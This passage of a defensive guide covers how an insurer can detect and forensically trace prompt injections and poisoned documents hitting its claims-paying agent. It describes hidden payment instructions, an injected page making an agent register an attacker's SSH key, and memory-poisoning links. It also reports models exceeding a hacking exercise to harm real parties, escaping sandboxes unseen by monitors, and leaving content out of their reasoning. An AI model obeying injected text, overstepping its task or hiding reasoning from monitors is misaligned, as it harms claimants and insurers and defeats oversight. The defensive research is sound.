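Chen and colleagues studied a log of web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026. The agent's classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and the researchers added as many as 3,000 pages a day that matched a list of suspicious patterns. After they removed duplicates, about 1.09 million pages remained. Three language models judged each page twice, and the researchers kept the pages that received at least four of the six votes. That left 58,036 pages with injections, or 5.3 per cent of the suspicious pages, counted whether or not the agent obeyed the injections.

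The researchers used this material to train and test detectors. They made a version of each page with the injection and one without, so a detector could not succeed by learning which topics or layouts attackers prefer. On the HTML source of the test pages, GPT-6 Astra caught about 97 per cent of injections but also flagged 14 per cent of clean pages. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged only 4 per cent of clean pages but caught about 80 per cent of injections. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to judge between a quarter and a third of the pages, so an operator using it would need a rule for pages without a verdict.

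BrowseSafe-Guard, a much smaller detector that the researchers trained on these pairs, did better. With its threshold set to flag just under 1 per cent of clean pages, it caught about 97 per cent of injections in HTML and about 84 per cent in pages converted to lightly formatted text. The second figure is closer to the insurer's case because its agent reads converted letters. Scanning the original letters as well could help. One model's true positive rate rose from 74 to 88 per cent when Chen and colleagues counted an attack as caught if the model flagged any of three versions of the page, though this would also add false alarms.

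Liu's reservation about PIGuard also applies to BrowseSafe-Guard's results, because BrowseSafe-Guard was trained and tested on pages from the same collection. That collection also leaves out any injection that both the original classifier and the list of patterns missed.

Rechecking the log can be useful even when the model doing the check is the one that runs the agent. Across 15 models, in 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model flagged it when its only task was to classify the page. The insurer could have its agent's model reread each letter as a classifier before releasing a payment, which would probably catch some of the instructions the agent had just obeyed.

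### Attackers who keep trying

Detectors do much worse when an attacker can revise a failed attempt. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes an automated attack that received the detector's verdict and confidence score after every try. It succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against three detectors, including Meta's Prompt Guard, and 71 per cent against PIGuard. An operator should therefore keep detector scores in the log and never show them to the sender.

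Chen and colleagues put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A program then rewrote each failed injection, making up to 64 attempts on each of 1,024 tasks.

| | Without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds on the first attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Attack succeeds within 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
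| Agent completes its task when there is no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

The detector mainly made the attacker work longer. This still helps an insurer that keeps a log, because each failed attempt adds a letter it can compare with the others. The attacking program could also study how the agent responded, whereas a dishonest claimant sees little more than whether the money arrives.

The choice of agent mattered more than the detector. With no detector, the same kind of attack succeeded on 95 per cent of tasks against Kimi K2 but on 31 per cent against Claude Sonnet 5. When the attacker's goal was to change something, such as by making a payment, the attack succeeded against Sonnet 5 on 8 per cent of tasks.

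Some newer models resist these attacks better still. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's tests of 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. Safeguards around the model also cut an adaptive attacker's success rate from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent in Anthropic's browser tests of the older Opus 4.5. At rates this low, few attacks on the insurer would succeed, but it would have to find them among millions of letters.

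### Comparing the agent's actions with the request

An operator can also check whether the agent did what its user asked, without analyzing the letter's wording. OWASP recommends recording the agent's stated plan alongside its tool calls, so that software can flag a call that departs from the plan. It also suggests alerts for sensitive operations that the agent performs after retrieving outside material. The insurer's agent reads a letter before every payment, so that alert would go off every time. Narrower rules would work better, such as flagging a second payment on one claim or a payment to an account that is not on file.

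These rules cannot show whether an expected type of action happened for the wrong reason. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that saves the agent's state when a tool returns new material. Before an action takes effect, the system restores that state and repeats the step with the same user request, but with instructions stripped from the returned material. It does not carry out any tool calls during the repeat. If the agent no longer proposes the action, the stripped instructions probably prompted it.

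No attack succeeded against this system in the main AgentDojo tests, which covered three models and three types of attack. The strongest competing defence let through 1.54 to 7.26 per cent of attacks, depending on the model. This system raised false alarms in 2.06 to 5.15 per cent of harmless cases.

The insurer could use the same test before each payment, but its software would have to remove only the instructions from the letter. A legitimate payment also depends on the letter, which may give the date of the damage and the cost of the repair. If the software removed those facts too, legitimate payments would look suspicious. The test might miss a forged policy document that states a false limit, since it contains no instruction to remove.

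An operator should not treat a correctly completed task as a sign of safety. Chen and colleagues found that the agent also completed the user's legitimate task in 182 of the 194 attacks that changed something despite BrowseSafe-Guard. The insurer's agent could settle a claim correctly and make an additional payment in the same run.

### Grouping similar text across senders

Attackers reuse text that works, and people copy it from one another. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 archive for 3,963 suspicious phrases, and added results from two search engines for internet-connected machines. They confirmed 15,387 injections, 95 per cent of which used one of 54 templates (wordings with a few changeable parts). One template appeared on 1,018 hosts, almost always on a single page of each, so a site's owner would usually have seen only one instance of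 it.

The insurer could look for such templates in its letters as follows:

1. Split each letter into sentences, and replace names, dates and amounts with placeholders.
2. Compute an embedding of each sentence, so that rewordings end up close together.
3. Group similar sentences, and count how many unrelated claimants sent each one.
4. Remove groups that match known harmless text, such as the insurer's own forms.
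5. Send the remaining groups to an employee, starting with those that a detector scored highly or that occur only in hidden text.

Working with individual sentences matters because an attacker can surround the same malicious line with a different honest story each time. The fourth step will need regular attention because most large groups will be harmless. Law firms and garages use standard letters, and many claimants now have a chatbot draft theirs.

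Grouping similar inputs can make weak evidence useful. A detector score of 0.4 on one letter means little, but the same unusual sentence with that score in letters from 30 claimants with no known connection is worth investigating. The match does not prove that the claimants conspired, because the sentence may have come from a garage they all used.

### Watching what the agent remembers

Microsoft (2026) found a commercial form of memory poisoning by reviewing links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. Companies had put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites, and similar links appeared in emails. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request for a summary, along with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.

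Microsoft identified 50 such prompts from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The companies were all real businesses, not criminal groups. The prompts were similar, which led Microsoft to publicly available tools advertised by their makers as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

An investigator would need the assistant's record of memory writes to tell whether it had saved the instruction, because the links showed only what the companies attempted. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time.

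Microsoft also published searches that its customers could run on their own email, chat messages and records of clicked links. The searches look for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt already filled in, where the prompt contains words such as "remember", "trusted" or "citation". The sample searches cover one week and can be extended to 30 days. Even a 30-day search run on the day of publication would have missed the first half of a 60-day period like the one Microsoft had studied.

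The insurer can watch memory more closely because its agent should write few notes. An employee could read every new note that names a garage, changes a payment rule or removes a check, and compare it with the letter the agent was reading at the time. The agent should never save a note such as "This garage's estimates need no second check" because of a claimant's letter. The insurer could hold these kinds of notes until somebody approves them, which would prevent the harm instead of only recording it.

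### Searching old letters for a new attack

A detector can only look for what its makers knew about when they built it. Chen and colleagues classified each injection in their log by its type, its place on the page and the attacker's goal. They had seen 481 combinations by the end of 2025, and another 133 had appeared by September 2026. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says that indirect injection is not a problem one can "solve" and move on from. Operators who store inputs can search the ones that passed earlier checks for attacks discovered since.

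Suppose a security company publishes a new attack pattern in which letters to an insurer contain a hidden statement that the insurer's own compliance team has already approved the claim. This example is invented, but it resembles a real case. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that Unit 42 reported in December 2025. Hidden text on the page claimed that a compliance team had approved the advertisement, apparently to fool an AI system that reviews advertisements. Unit 42 found the advertisement in records of web activity, but knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed AI reviewer.

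The insurer has 183 days of letters, or 3.66 million. If each is about the size of the one in the sample record, the originals and the converted texts take up about 57 GB. Khodayari and colleagues used a standard algorithm that looks for thousands of phrases in a single pass. At 100 MB a second, such a search of the insurer's letters would take about ten minutes. Before relying on it, the insurer should plant a few test letters in a copy of the store and check that the search finds them.

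Running a classifier on every letter in the store would also be affordable, at about $660 based on the 18 cents per 1,000 pages that Chen and colleagues give for BrowseSafe-Guard. But a false positive rate of 1 per cent would produce 36,600 false alarms, which would take 1,830 hours to check at three minutes each. A narrow search for the published pattern is therefore a better start.

In this invented case, the search finds 1,240 letters. Many of these matches will be harmless. In similar searches, Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about half of their matches. Google scanned archived web pages for well-known injection phrases and found that most matches were harmless, such as articles about prompt injection. Its Gemini model then sorted the matches, and people reviewed the results. Google repeated the scan on several versions of the archive and found that the number of malicious injections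 rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026.

The insurer can sort its matches the same way, using a model without tools so that it can't take actions if a letter misleads it. The sorting shows that 1,150 of the letters only quote the insurer's own correspondence. Employees then group the other 90 by wording and sender, and recalculate each payment from the photographs and the true policy terms.

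| Group | Letters | Senders | Agent paid | Overpaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same hidden sentence, always in an estimate from one garage | 61 | 58 | 49 | 9 claims, by 6,200 euros in total |
| Reworded versions from one account | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 claim, by 900 euros |
| Unrelated single letters | 17 | 17 | 11 | None |

The 12 letters look like the work of somebody who tested versions on the agent until one worked. The garage's case is less clear. In 40 of its 49 paid claims, the agent paid the correct amount, so the hidden sentence may have had no effect on them. The 58 claimants may not know about the sentence, and the insurer should speak to the garage before accusing any of them.

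The investigators should next read the garage's other letters, including those that did not match the pattern, because the garage may have worded the instruction differently in them. They should also search the agent's memory and the policy library for the same sentence. The insurer has already deleted letters older than six months, but it keeps coded payment records for three years and can use them to list earlier payments to the garage's account. It should suspend deletion for all 90 letters, add the pattern to its live filter, and record which version of the pattern it searched for and when.

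If the search had found nothing, the insurer could conclude only that this wording did not appear in the letters it still had. Tests can overstate how well explicit patterns detect attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that one set of patterns caught 97.8 per cent of the attacks in a public collection, but mainly because most of those attacks openly told the model to override its instructions, which is what the patterns looked for. Reading a random sample of the unmatched letters would not rule out injections either. If employees read 300 and found none, the share of unmatched letters containing an injection could still be as high as about 1 per cent, or 36,600 letters.

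## Tracing a harmful outcome back to the input that caused it

Finding a hidden instruction in a letter does not show that the instruction did any harm. In the invented example, a search of old letters found 49 paid claims with the same hidden sentence in an estimate from one garage, saying that the insurer's compliance team had already approved the claim. The agent overpaid nine of these claims and paid the other 40 correctly. The insurer needs to know whether the sentence caused the nine overpayments before it can recover money or accuse anyone.

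In the largest of the nine, the agent paid 1,900 euros four months ago to repair a car door, although the policy had a ceiling of 700 euros for such repairs. An investigator could proceed in this order:

1. Freeze the evidence by suspending deletion for the claim and copying the log, the policy documents, the agent's memory and the configuration.
2. Build a timeline of everything that entered the agent's context before the payment.
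3. List every cause that could explain the payment, including an honest mistake by the model.
4. Replay the decision many times from the recorded context.
5. Remove the suspect passage and replay the decision again.
6. Report each finding with a stated level of confidence.

Schneider and Breitinger (2023), in *Towards AI forensics*, reduce such investigations to whether the AI system caused the incident and why. They expect that investigators will often have only circumstantial evidence. Replays can sometimes provide firmer evidence.

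### Freezing the evidence and building the timeline

The insurer deletes the full text of a claim after six months, so the investigator has two months before the most useful evidence disappears. Other evidence changes from day to day, including the policy library, the agent's memory and the system prompt. Dehghantanha and Homayoun advise investigators to copy these with hashes and timestamps, and to accept that each copy shows only one moment. The investigator should finish copying before engineers fix anything, because their first change may be to the system prompt, and the replay requires the old version.

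An investigator can re-examine an ordinary computer's preserved disk as often as necessary. But an insurer that rents its language model from a provider can preserve everything except the model.

The timeline for the invented claim is short:

```
STAGE     TIME       WHAT HAPPENED                      WHAT ENTERED THE CONTEXT
request   10:02:09   handler-203 asks for a settlement  the request, one line long
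step 1    10:02:12   agent opens the letter             letter and estimate, with hidden sentence
step 2    10:02:15   agent searches the policies        ceiling of 700 euros for door repairs
step 3    10:02:19   agent requests photo grades        "light damage"
step 4    10:02:23   agent pays 1,900 euros             confirmation of the payment
```

The agent had read the correct limit before it paid, so a failed policy search did not cause the payment. If the hidden sentence caused it, the injection happened at step 1.

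### Listing the rival causes

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes several kinds of attack, drift and a substituted model. It also includes the possibility that a system working as built produced a harmful result without any attack. An investigator who has already found a hidden sentence can easily forget this last one. For the insurer's claim, the list might look like this:

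| Possible cause | What the investigator would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Hidden sentence in the estimate | The overpayment becomes rarer or stops without the sentence |
| Instruction from the handler | A message in the session tells the agent to ignore the ceiling |
| Forged policy document | The passage differs from the version the insurer approved |
| False note in the agent's memory | The context contains a note about this garage or about ceilings |
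| Fault in the surrounding software | The agent asked for one amount and the payment tool paid another |
| New or substituted model | Unrelated claims go wrong from the same date |
| Poisoned model | The overpayment continues without the sentence, and other overpaid claims share some feature |
| Drift | Similar errors increase gradually as the claims change |
| Honest model error | The overpayment recurs about as often without the sentence |

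The investigator can check some of these explanations immediately in the log. Suppose it shows that the handler's request was harmless, the policy passage was genuine, the agent had no relevant notes, and the payment tool paid what the agent asked for. The remaining explanations are the hidden sentence and some weakness or error in the model. The investigator can try to tell these apart by replaying the claim.

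### Replaying the claim

During a replay, software must intercept the agent's tool calls so that the agent cannot make a real payment. The software returns the logged result for each call, because a live search might return a newer policy. If the agent makes a call that it did not make the first time, the log will not contain a result for it. The investigator then has to either stop that run or supply a result from the frozen copies, and record which they did.

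The replay should start at step 1, where the letter entered the context, because by step 4 the context also contains what the agent has written. If the agent noted after reading the letter that the claim already had approval, deleting the hidden sentence at step 4 would leave that note in place. The overpayment might then recur, and the investigator would wrongly conclude that the hidden sentence did not cause it.

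One replay is not enough to trace a harmful outcome to its input, because a vendor-hosted model can give different results even at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, as Yun and colleagues warn. A slight difference in calculation can change one word of the output, which can lead to a different payment several steps later.

Suppose that the investigator runs the claim 20 times with the complete context and 20 times without the hidden sentence. The agent makes the wrongful payment in 14 of the 20 runs with the sentence and in none of the 20 runs without it. If the sentence made no difference, the probability that all 14 would fall in the group with the sentence is

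C(20, 14) / C(40, 14) = 38,760 / 23,206,929,840 ≈ 0.0000017

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. That is less than two in a million, so chance is a very poor explanation.

The test measures the rates themselves less precisely. At 95 per cent confidence, the true rate of wrongful payments could be from about 46 to 88 per cent with the sentence, and as high as 14 per cent without it. Lowering the 14 per cent limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 runs without the sentence, none of them producing a wrongful payment.

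These limits affect what the investigator can conclude about the original payment. If the true rates are 70 per cent with the sentence and 14 per cent without it, at least (70 − 14)/70, or 80 per cent, of the wrongful payments made with the sentence present would not have happened without it. If the rate with the sentence is only 46 per cent, that minimum falls to about 70 per cent. The sentence therefore probably caused this overpayment, but the replays do not prove it.

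Deleting a sentence also shortens the context, which could itself affect the agent. A few more invented runs can check this:

| What the agent receives | Wrongful payments in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Complete recorded context | 14 |
| Hidden sentence removed | 0 |
| Hidden sentence replaced by a harmless one of equal length | 0 |
| Hidden sentence kept, garage's small print removed | 13 |
| Hidden sentence added to a similar, honest claim | 11 |

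The result with the harmless replacement makes the change in length an unlikely explanation. The runs without the small print suggest that the small print played little part, and the sentence also works in the honest claim.

Removal tests can still go wrong. If the claimant's covering letter also said that the claim had approval, either statement might be enough to mislead the agent. Removing them one at a time would then change nothing, so the investigator should also remove them together. Deleting too much can also spoil the test. For example, removing the repair cost could stop the payment simply because any payment depends on it.

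The replays cannot show who wrote the sentence or whether the garage knew about it. The investigator also has to test the other eight overpayments separately. The 40 correct payments do not show that the sentence was harmless, because it could cause an overpayment only where the estimate was higher than the policy allowed.

Harmful behaviour may recur much less often than in this example. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set for the model Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The incident concerned the model's own conduct, not a crafted input, but a single replay would miss any behaviour that occurred at this rate about four times in five. An investigator would need 13 runs for a 95 per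 cent chance of seeing it at least once. Yun and colleagues had only one case suitable for a removal test. They ran it twice with the suspect text and twice without, and no incident occurred in any of the four runs, which were too few to show whether the text had an effect.

### If the provider has changed the model

After four months, the provider may have updated or withdrawn the model that made the payment. If the log records a dated version, the insurer should ask whether the provider still offers that version or can run the replays itself.

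If only a newer model is available, a positive result is stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose the newer model overpays in nine of 20 runs with the sentence and in none without it. This shows that the sentence can mislead a related model, which supports the claim that it misled the older one but does not prove it. If the newer model never overpays, the investigator has learned very little, because the provider may have trained it to resist such sentences.

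Schneider and Breitinger describe a similar fallback for physical devices. An investigator who cannot examine the drone involved in an incident may be able to obtain one of the same type. This fallback is less reliable for language models, since two versions with similar names can behave quite differently.

The insurer can prepare for unannounced changes by replaying the same 100 ordinary claims every week and keeping the results. If the decisions suddenly differ more than they usually do between runs, the model or the way the provider runs it has probably changed. The investigator can use these results to judge how far to trust a replay, though not to recover the old model. Because a change could come at any time, the investigator also has good reason to run the replays as soon as somebody disputes a payment.

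### Stating the confidence of each finding

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend giving each claim in a report its own level of confidence. The investigator of the garage's estimate could report:

| Finding | Confidence | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent read the hidden sentence before it paid | High | Stored context and order of steps |
| The sentence makes this overpayment more likely | High, for the version tested | 14 of 20 runs against 0 of 20 |
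| The sentence caused this overpayment | Medium | The same runs, allowing for their small number |
| The garage added the sentence on purpose | Not established | Nothing in the log bears on it |

Each finding should point to the exact record that supports it. The report should also list what the investigator could not check, such as whether the provider's version name still refers to the same model.

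### Three families of tracing method

The insurer's investigator had one obvious suspect, but the source of a harmful outcome is harder to find when an agent has read 200 web pages in a day. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the existing methods for finding the source into three families and describes an attack that is difficult to trace with any of them.

In one example, a user asks an agent to download a software release from a website and upload it to a code repository. The release page contains a malicious instruction. While uploading the release, the agent also registers an attacker's SSH key, a credential that lets its holder log in without a password. It then fetches emails, verifies the account and clears its working memory. The auditor starts with only the last action, the clearing of memory.

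Methods that **follow data dependencies** connect two tool calls when one uses data from the other, then work backwards from the suspicious call. They work well when a value passes visibly from step to step, such as an account number that appears in a letter and then in a payment. In the SSH example, the calls that fetch emails and clear the memory take no parameters, so these methods cannot connect them to the key.

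Contribution-scoring methods estimate how much each passage contributed to the suspicious action. They might correctly pick out the release page, but they do not recover the steps between the page and the action, so the auditor could delete the page and leave the attacker's key in place.

Methods that remove passages from the input automate the removal test. Their weakness is that legitimate text also influences what an agent does. Removing the results of ordinary repository work might also stop the memory clearing, so the auditor may find several apparent sources.

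Data dependencies would be little help with the garage's estimate, because the hidden sentence contains no value that reappears in the payment. Removing passages one at a time works but can take many runs. Testing 16 passages with 20 runs each would take 320. Removing half the remaining candidates in each round would find a single cause in four rounds, or 80 runs, but this fails if two passages can each cause the harm alone.

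### How AgentTracer works

Yao and colleagues designed AgentTracer to connect tool calls by the task they serve, even when no data passes between them. In the SSH example it works like this:

1. The auditor supplies the suspicious call, which here is the memory clearing. The software finds it in the log and cuts out the stretch between that call and the user request before it. If several calls match, it tries the newest first.
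2. It sets aside failed tool calls and the reasoning behind them.
3. A language model reads what the agent wrote before each remaining call. It extracts what the agent based its decision on, what it meant to do and what it expected to obtain. The software matches these to the calls that ran and links each call to the material that prompted it.
4. It works out what the user's request allowed. A store of general knowledge about 11 types of operation fills in steps that users leave unsaid, such as finding a file before uploading it.
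5. It compares each call with that permission on three points: the action, its target, and any conditions, such as an amount. Nothing in a request to upload a release allows the agent to register a new key.
6. Starting from the memory clearing, it follows the unauthorised calls backwards. If the trail begins at outside material, it reports that material as the source and the log line where it entered the context as the injection point. Otherwise it does not call the incident an injection, since the agent may have misunderstood its task.

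With the full chain, the auditor can revoke the attacker's key and check what happened in the repository.

The permission rule in step 4 would suit the insurer. If a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, AgentTracer lets the agent take the payee and the amount from the file, but no new tasks. Similarly, if the insurer asks an agent to settle a claim, the agent could take the date, the damage and the cost from the letter, but not approval for the payment. The insurer's investigator should still read the failed calls that AgentTracer sets aside, because a blocked attempt can show what the attacker wanted.

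### How well it did

Yao and colleagues reproduced successful attacks from two public test collections and mixed the resulting logs with five months of ordinary logs, which contained 1,800 user requests, 9,000 tool calls and no injections. An attack averaged about three tool calls, so ordinary calls outnumbered its calls by roughly 3,000 to one.

AgentTracer identified the exact injection point in 565 of 600 attacks (94.17 per cent). On average, 93.56 per cent of the calls in its reconstructed chains belonged to the attack (path precision). It recovered about 90 per cent of the attack's calls.

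The researchers compared the tracing method with five others and two general-purpose agents on a separate sample of 100 attacks. The table leaves out one of the agents, which did about as well as the other.

| Method | Approach | Correct injection point | Attack's calls recovered | Path precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTracer | Task and permission | 94% | 88% | 93% |
| AgentArmor | Dependencies | 76% | 94% | 54% |
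| Agent-BOM | Dependencies | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| AuthGraph | Authorisation | 68% | 88% | 75% |
| ARGUS | Removal | 70% | 80% | 67% |
| NeuroTaint | Removal | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| Codex | General agent reading the log | 70% | 46% | 51% |

AgentArmor found more of the attack but also flagged many calls that weren't part of it. Codex, with no special tracing method, identified the injection point as often as the better specialised tools, so an insurer without those tools could reasonably start with Codex. The comparison included no method that scores contributions. The researchers also had to rebuild some of the rival methods from published descriptions, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

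AgentTracer's first step discards nearly all of the ordinary logs, so the task was probably less difficult than the ratio of 3,000 to one suggests. A bigger limitation is that the researchers traced only successful attacks. They did not trace any incident that began with an agent's own error, so nobody knows how often the tool would wrongly attribute such an error to a harmless document. They did check 394 decisions from 100 harmless logs. In 25 of those decisions, about 6 per cent, the agent had departed from its user's request without any injection. AgentTracer wrongly marked 13 of the other 369 as unauthorised, a false positive rate of 3.52 per cent.

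### When the reasoning is missing or misleading

AgentTracer needs the reasoning that the agent wrote before each call. When the researchers linked calls only by their order in time, the tool's accuracy in identifying the injection point fell from 91 to 74 per cent, and the share of the attack's calls that it recovered fell from 90 to 59 per cent. They expect a similar loss when an agent's log has no reasoning.

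Attacks that leave no sign in an agent's written reasoning may become more common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. An agent with that ability could follow an injected instruction without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

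Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. An injected instruction could tell a model to do this. AISI tested this ability only with explicit instructions and has no figures for ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more capable, based on two measures that it calls imperfect.

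A log of a model's actions alone is not always enough either. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, without its safeguards, against a monitor that had access only to the model's actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for testing, the model escaped without raising an alarm in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The 45 per cent excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which the model refused. An investigator with weeks to study a log may do better than a live monitor.

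Even when an agent's reasoning is available, it can mislead. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) ran simulated copies of the hacking exercise. The model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. An investigator who accepted the written reasoning would have attributed these attacks to a misunderstanding. The insurer's investigator can use an agent's reasoning to choose which passage to test first, but should rely on the replays to judge whether that passage mattered.

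### Findings at three levels of access

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate the effect of access with a hypothetical financial advisory firm. The firm's AI assistant, supplied by a third party, starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider, the firm and an outside regulator each investigate.

| Investigator | Evidence within reach | Finding | Confidence |
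|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, with the model's internals | Trained parameters, fine-tuning data, training configuration | Poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data appear to explain the steering | High |
| Firm, with the deployment logs | Prompts, customer history, retrieval store, tool calls, policy checks | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the steering, and the checks ran as configured | Medium |
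| Regulator, with outputs only | Transcripts and reported version names | The harmful behaviour is systematic, but its cause could lie in the model or its inputs | Low |

Fine-tuning data are the examples a developer uses to adapt a trained model to a particular job. The firm's replay suggests that its own documents did not cause the harmful outcome, but the firm cannot inspect the model and needs the provider's help to investigate further. The regulator has to study a substitute model that imitates the assistant, and later learns that the provider has already updated the original. In its incident report, the firm combines its own evidence with the provider's and states its confidence in each part separately.

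More access does not always lead to a better answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun caution that methods for linking a large model's behaviour to its training data are often approximate and hard for others to reproduce. In the case of the garage's estimate, the insurer is better placed than the provider because it has the letter, the context and the tool results. A provider with a zero-retention contract may have none of these. A claimant who sees only the insurer's decision is in much the same position as the regulator.

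Outsiders can sometimes get further, but they depend on whoever holds the evidence. In July and August 2026, three researchers investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that they spent six days on OpenAI's premises, although OpenAI had planned for two. OpenAI also set the period they could examine. It invited them back after they questioned how it had put its datasets together, and again after they noted that the data were incomplete. On the last visit it gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 in free credits for experiments. A regulator or claimant who asks the insurer for records should likewise ask from the start how the insurer selected them.

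### Rehearsing an investigation

An operator can check whether its log would support an investigation before a real incident. Siva Kumar and colleagues, who advised developers in 2020 to run the attacks they feared most and trace them through the logs, left open which evidence an investigator should collect after an attack and how. A rehearsal can answer both questions for one particular system. The insurer's could go as follows:

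1. An employee sets up a copy of the claims system that cannot make real payments, and plants a known attack among a day's ordinary claims. The attack should have a harmless goal that is easy to recognise, such as a one-euro payment to a test account.
2. The employee confirms that the attack worked. This may take several attempts, because newer models resist many known attacks.
3. Some weeks later, an investigator who knows nothing about the attack receives the claim number, a complaint that the payment was wrong, and access to the log.
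4. The investigator names the cause and the injection point, lists the steps that followed from it, and cites a record for each finding.
5. The employee compares the answer with what really happened. Useful measures are whether the injection point is right, how many of the attack's steps the investigator found, how many innocent steps the answer includes, and how long the work took.

Some rehearsals should contain no attack, because an investigator who has practised only on attacks may learn to find one every time. For example, the employee could choose a payment that was wrong because the agent misread a date, and leave an unrelated suspicious sentence in the letter. Other rehearsals should use a claim that is nearly six months old, or one handled by a model version the provider has since withdrawn.

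A rehearsal with the sample record from earlier could well reveal that tool descriptions are missing. The record lists the agent's tools by name, but a language model usually also receives a written description of each tool, and engineers edit these descriptions. If the stored context leaves them out, a replay will use the current wording, and the investigator may mistake the effect of an edit for evidence about the letter. To prevent this, the insurer would have to keep every version of the descriptions and note in each record which one the agent received.

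## Tracing poisoned documents and training data

An investigator who replays a claim must choose which passage to remove, but sometimes none looks suspicious. In the earlier sample record, a forged policy document led the insurer's agent to overpay water-damage claim 48213, but the letter and the policy passage the agent had read both looked ordinary.

Poisoned training data are harder still to find, because the photographs that taught the classifier its error belong to other claims. In both cases, the investigator needs records that link the decision to its sources:

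| What the investigator asks | Record that answers it |
|---|---|
| Which passages did the search find? | The search ranking with scores, including passages just below the cut-off |
| What did the document say that day? | Every version, with its hash and the dates it was in use |
| Who added it? | The upload history: account, time and approver |
| Which other decisions used it? | An index from each document version to the records that retrieved it |
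| Which examples trained this classifier? | A list, for each model version, of every training photograph with its grade and source |

### RAGForensics

The insurer's system fetches documents and gives them to a language model, a method usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics as the first tool for tracing planted texts in such a system. RAGForensics needs the user's question, the wrong answer and access to the document collection.

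The tool fetches the five texts closest to the question and uses a language model to check whether each one would lead to the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is true. It sets aside the texts that would and repeats the search until it has found five that would not. If the system still gives the same wrong answer without the suspect texts, the researchers conclude that no attack caused the error.

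In tests on three collections of questions and documents with three kinds of attack, the tool missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the harmless ones.

### RAGOrigin, step by step

The same team, with two additional members, built a successor called RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Who Taught the Lie?* It relies on two things that a planted text must do to succeed: rank high in the search, and lead the model to the attacker's answer. Applied to the insurer's forged policy, it would work like this:

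1. **Choose the texts to examine.** The software ranks every passage in the library by its similarity to the agent's search, "ceiling for water damage". It gives the passages to a language model in groups of five and checks whether each group alone produces the wrong answer, "no ceiling applies". It stops once half the groups it has tried do not. Suppose the first group contains the forged policy, and the second contains another planted text, a page of frequently asked questions. If the third and fourth groups give the right answer, the software stops there with 20 passages.
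2. **Score each passage.** The similarity score comes from the search itself. For relevance, a small language model reads the passage, and the software measures how much probability the model then gives to the words of the question. For influence, it measures how much probability the model gives to the wrong answer after reading the passage and the question.
3. **Combine the scores.** The three scores use different scales, so the software restates each as a distance from the average of the 20 passages, in standard deviations. The responsibility score is the mean of the three results.
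4. **Separate the guilty texts.** A standard algorithm called K-means splits the passages into two groups with similar scores. The tool reports the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

Invented scores for the 20 passages might be:

| Passage | Similarity | Relevance | Influence | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged policy, version 7 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| Planted page of questions | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
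| Genuine guide to water damage | 1.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| The other 17, on average | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The genuine guide matches the search almost as well as the planted page, but it does not lead the model to the wrong answer, so it falls in the harmless group.

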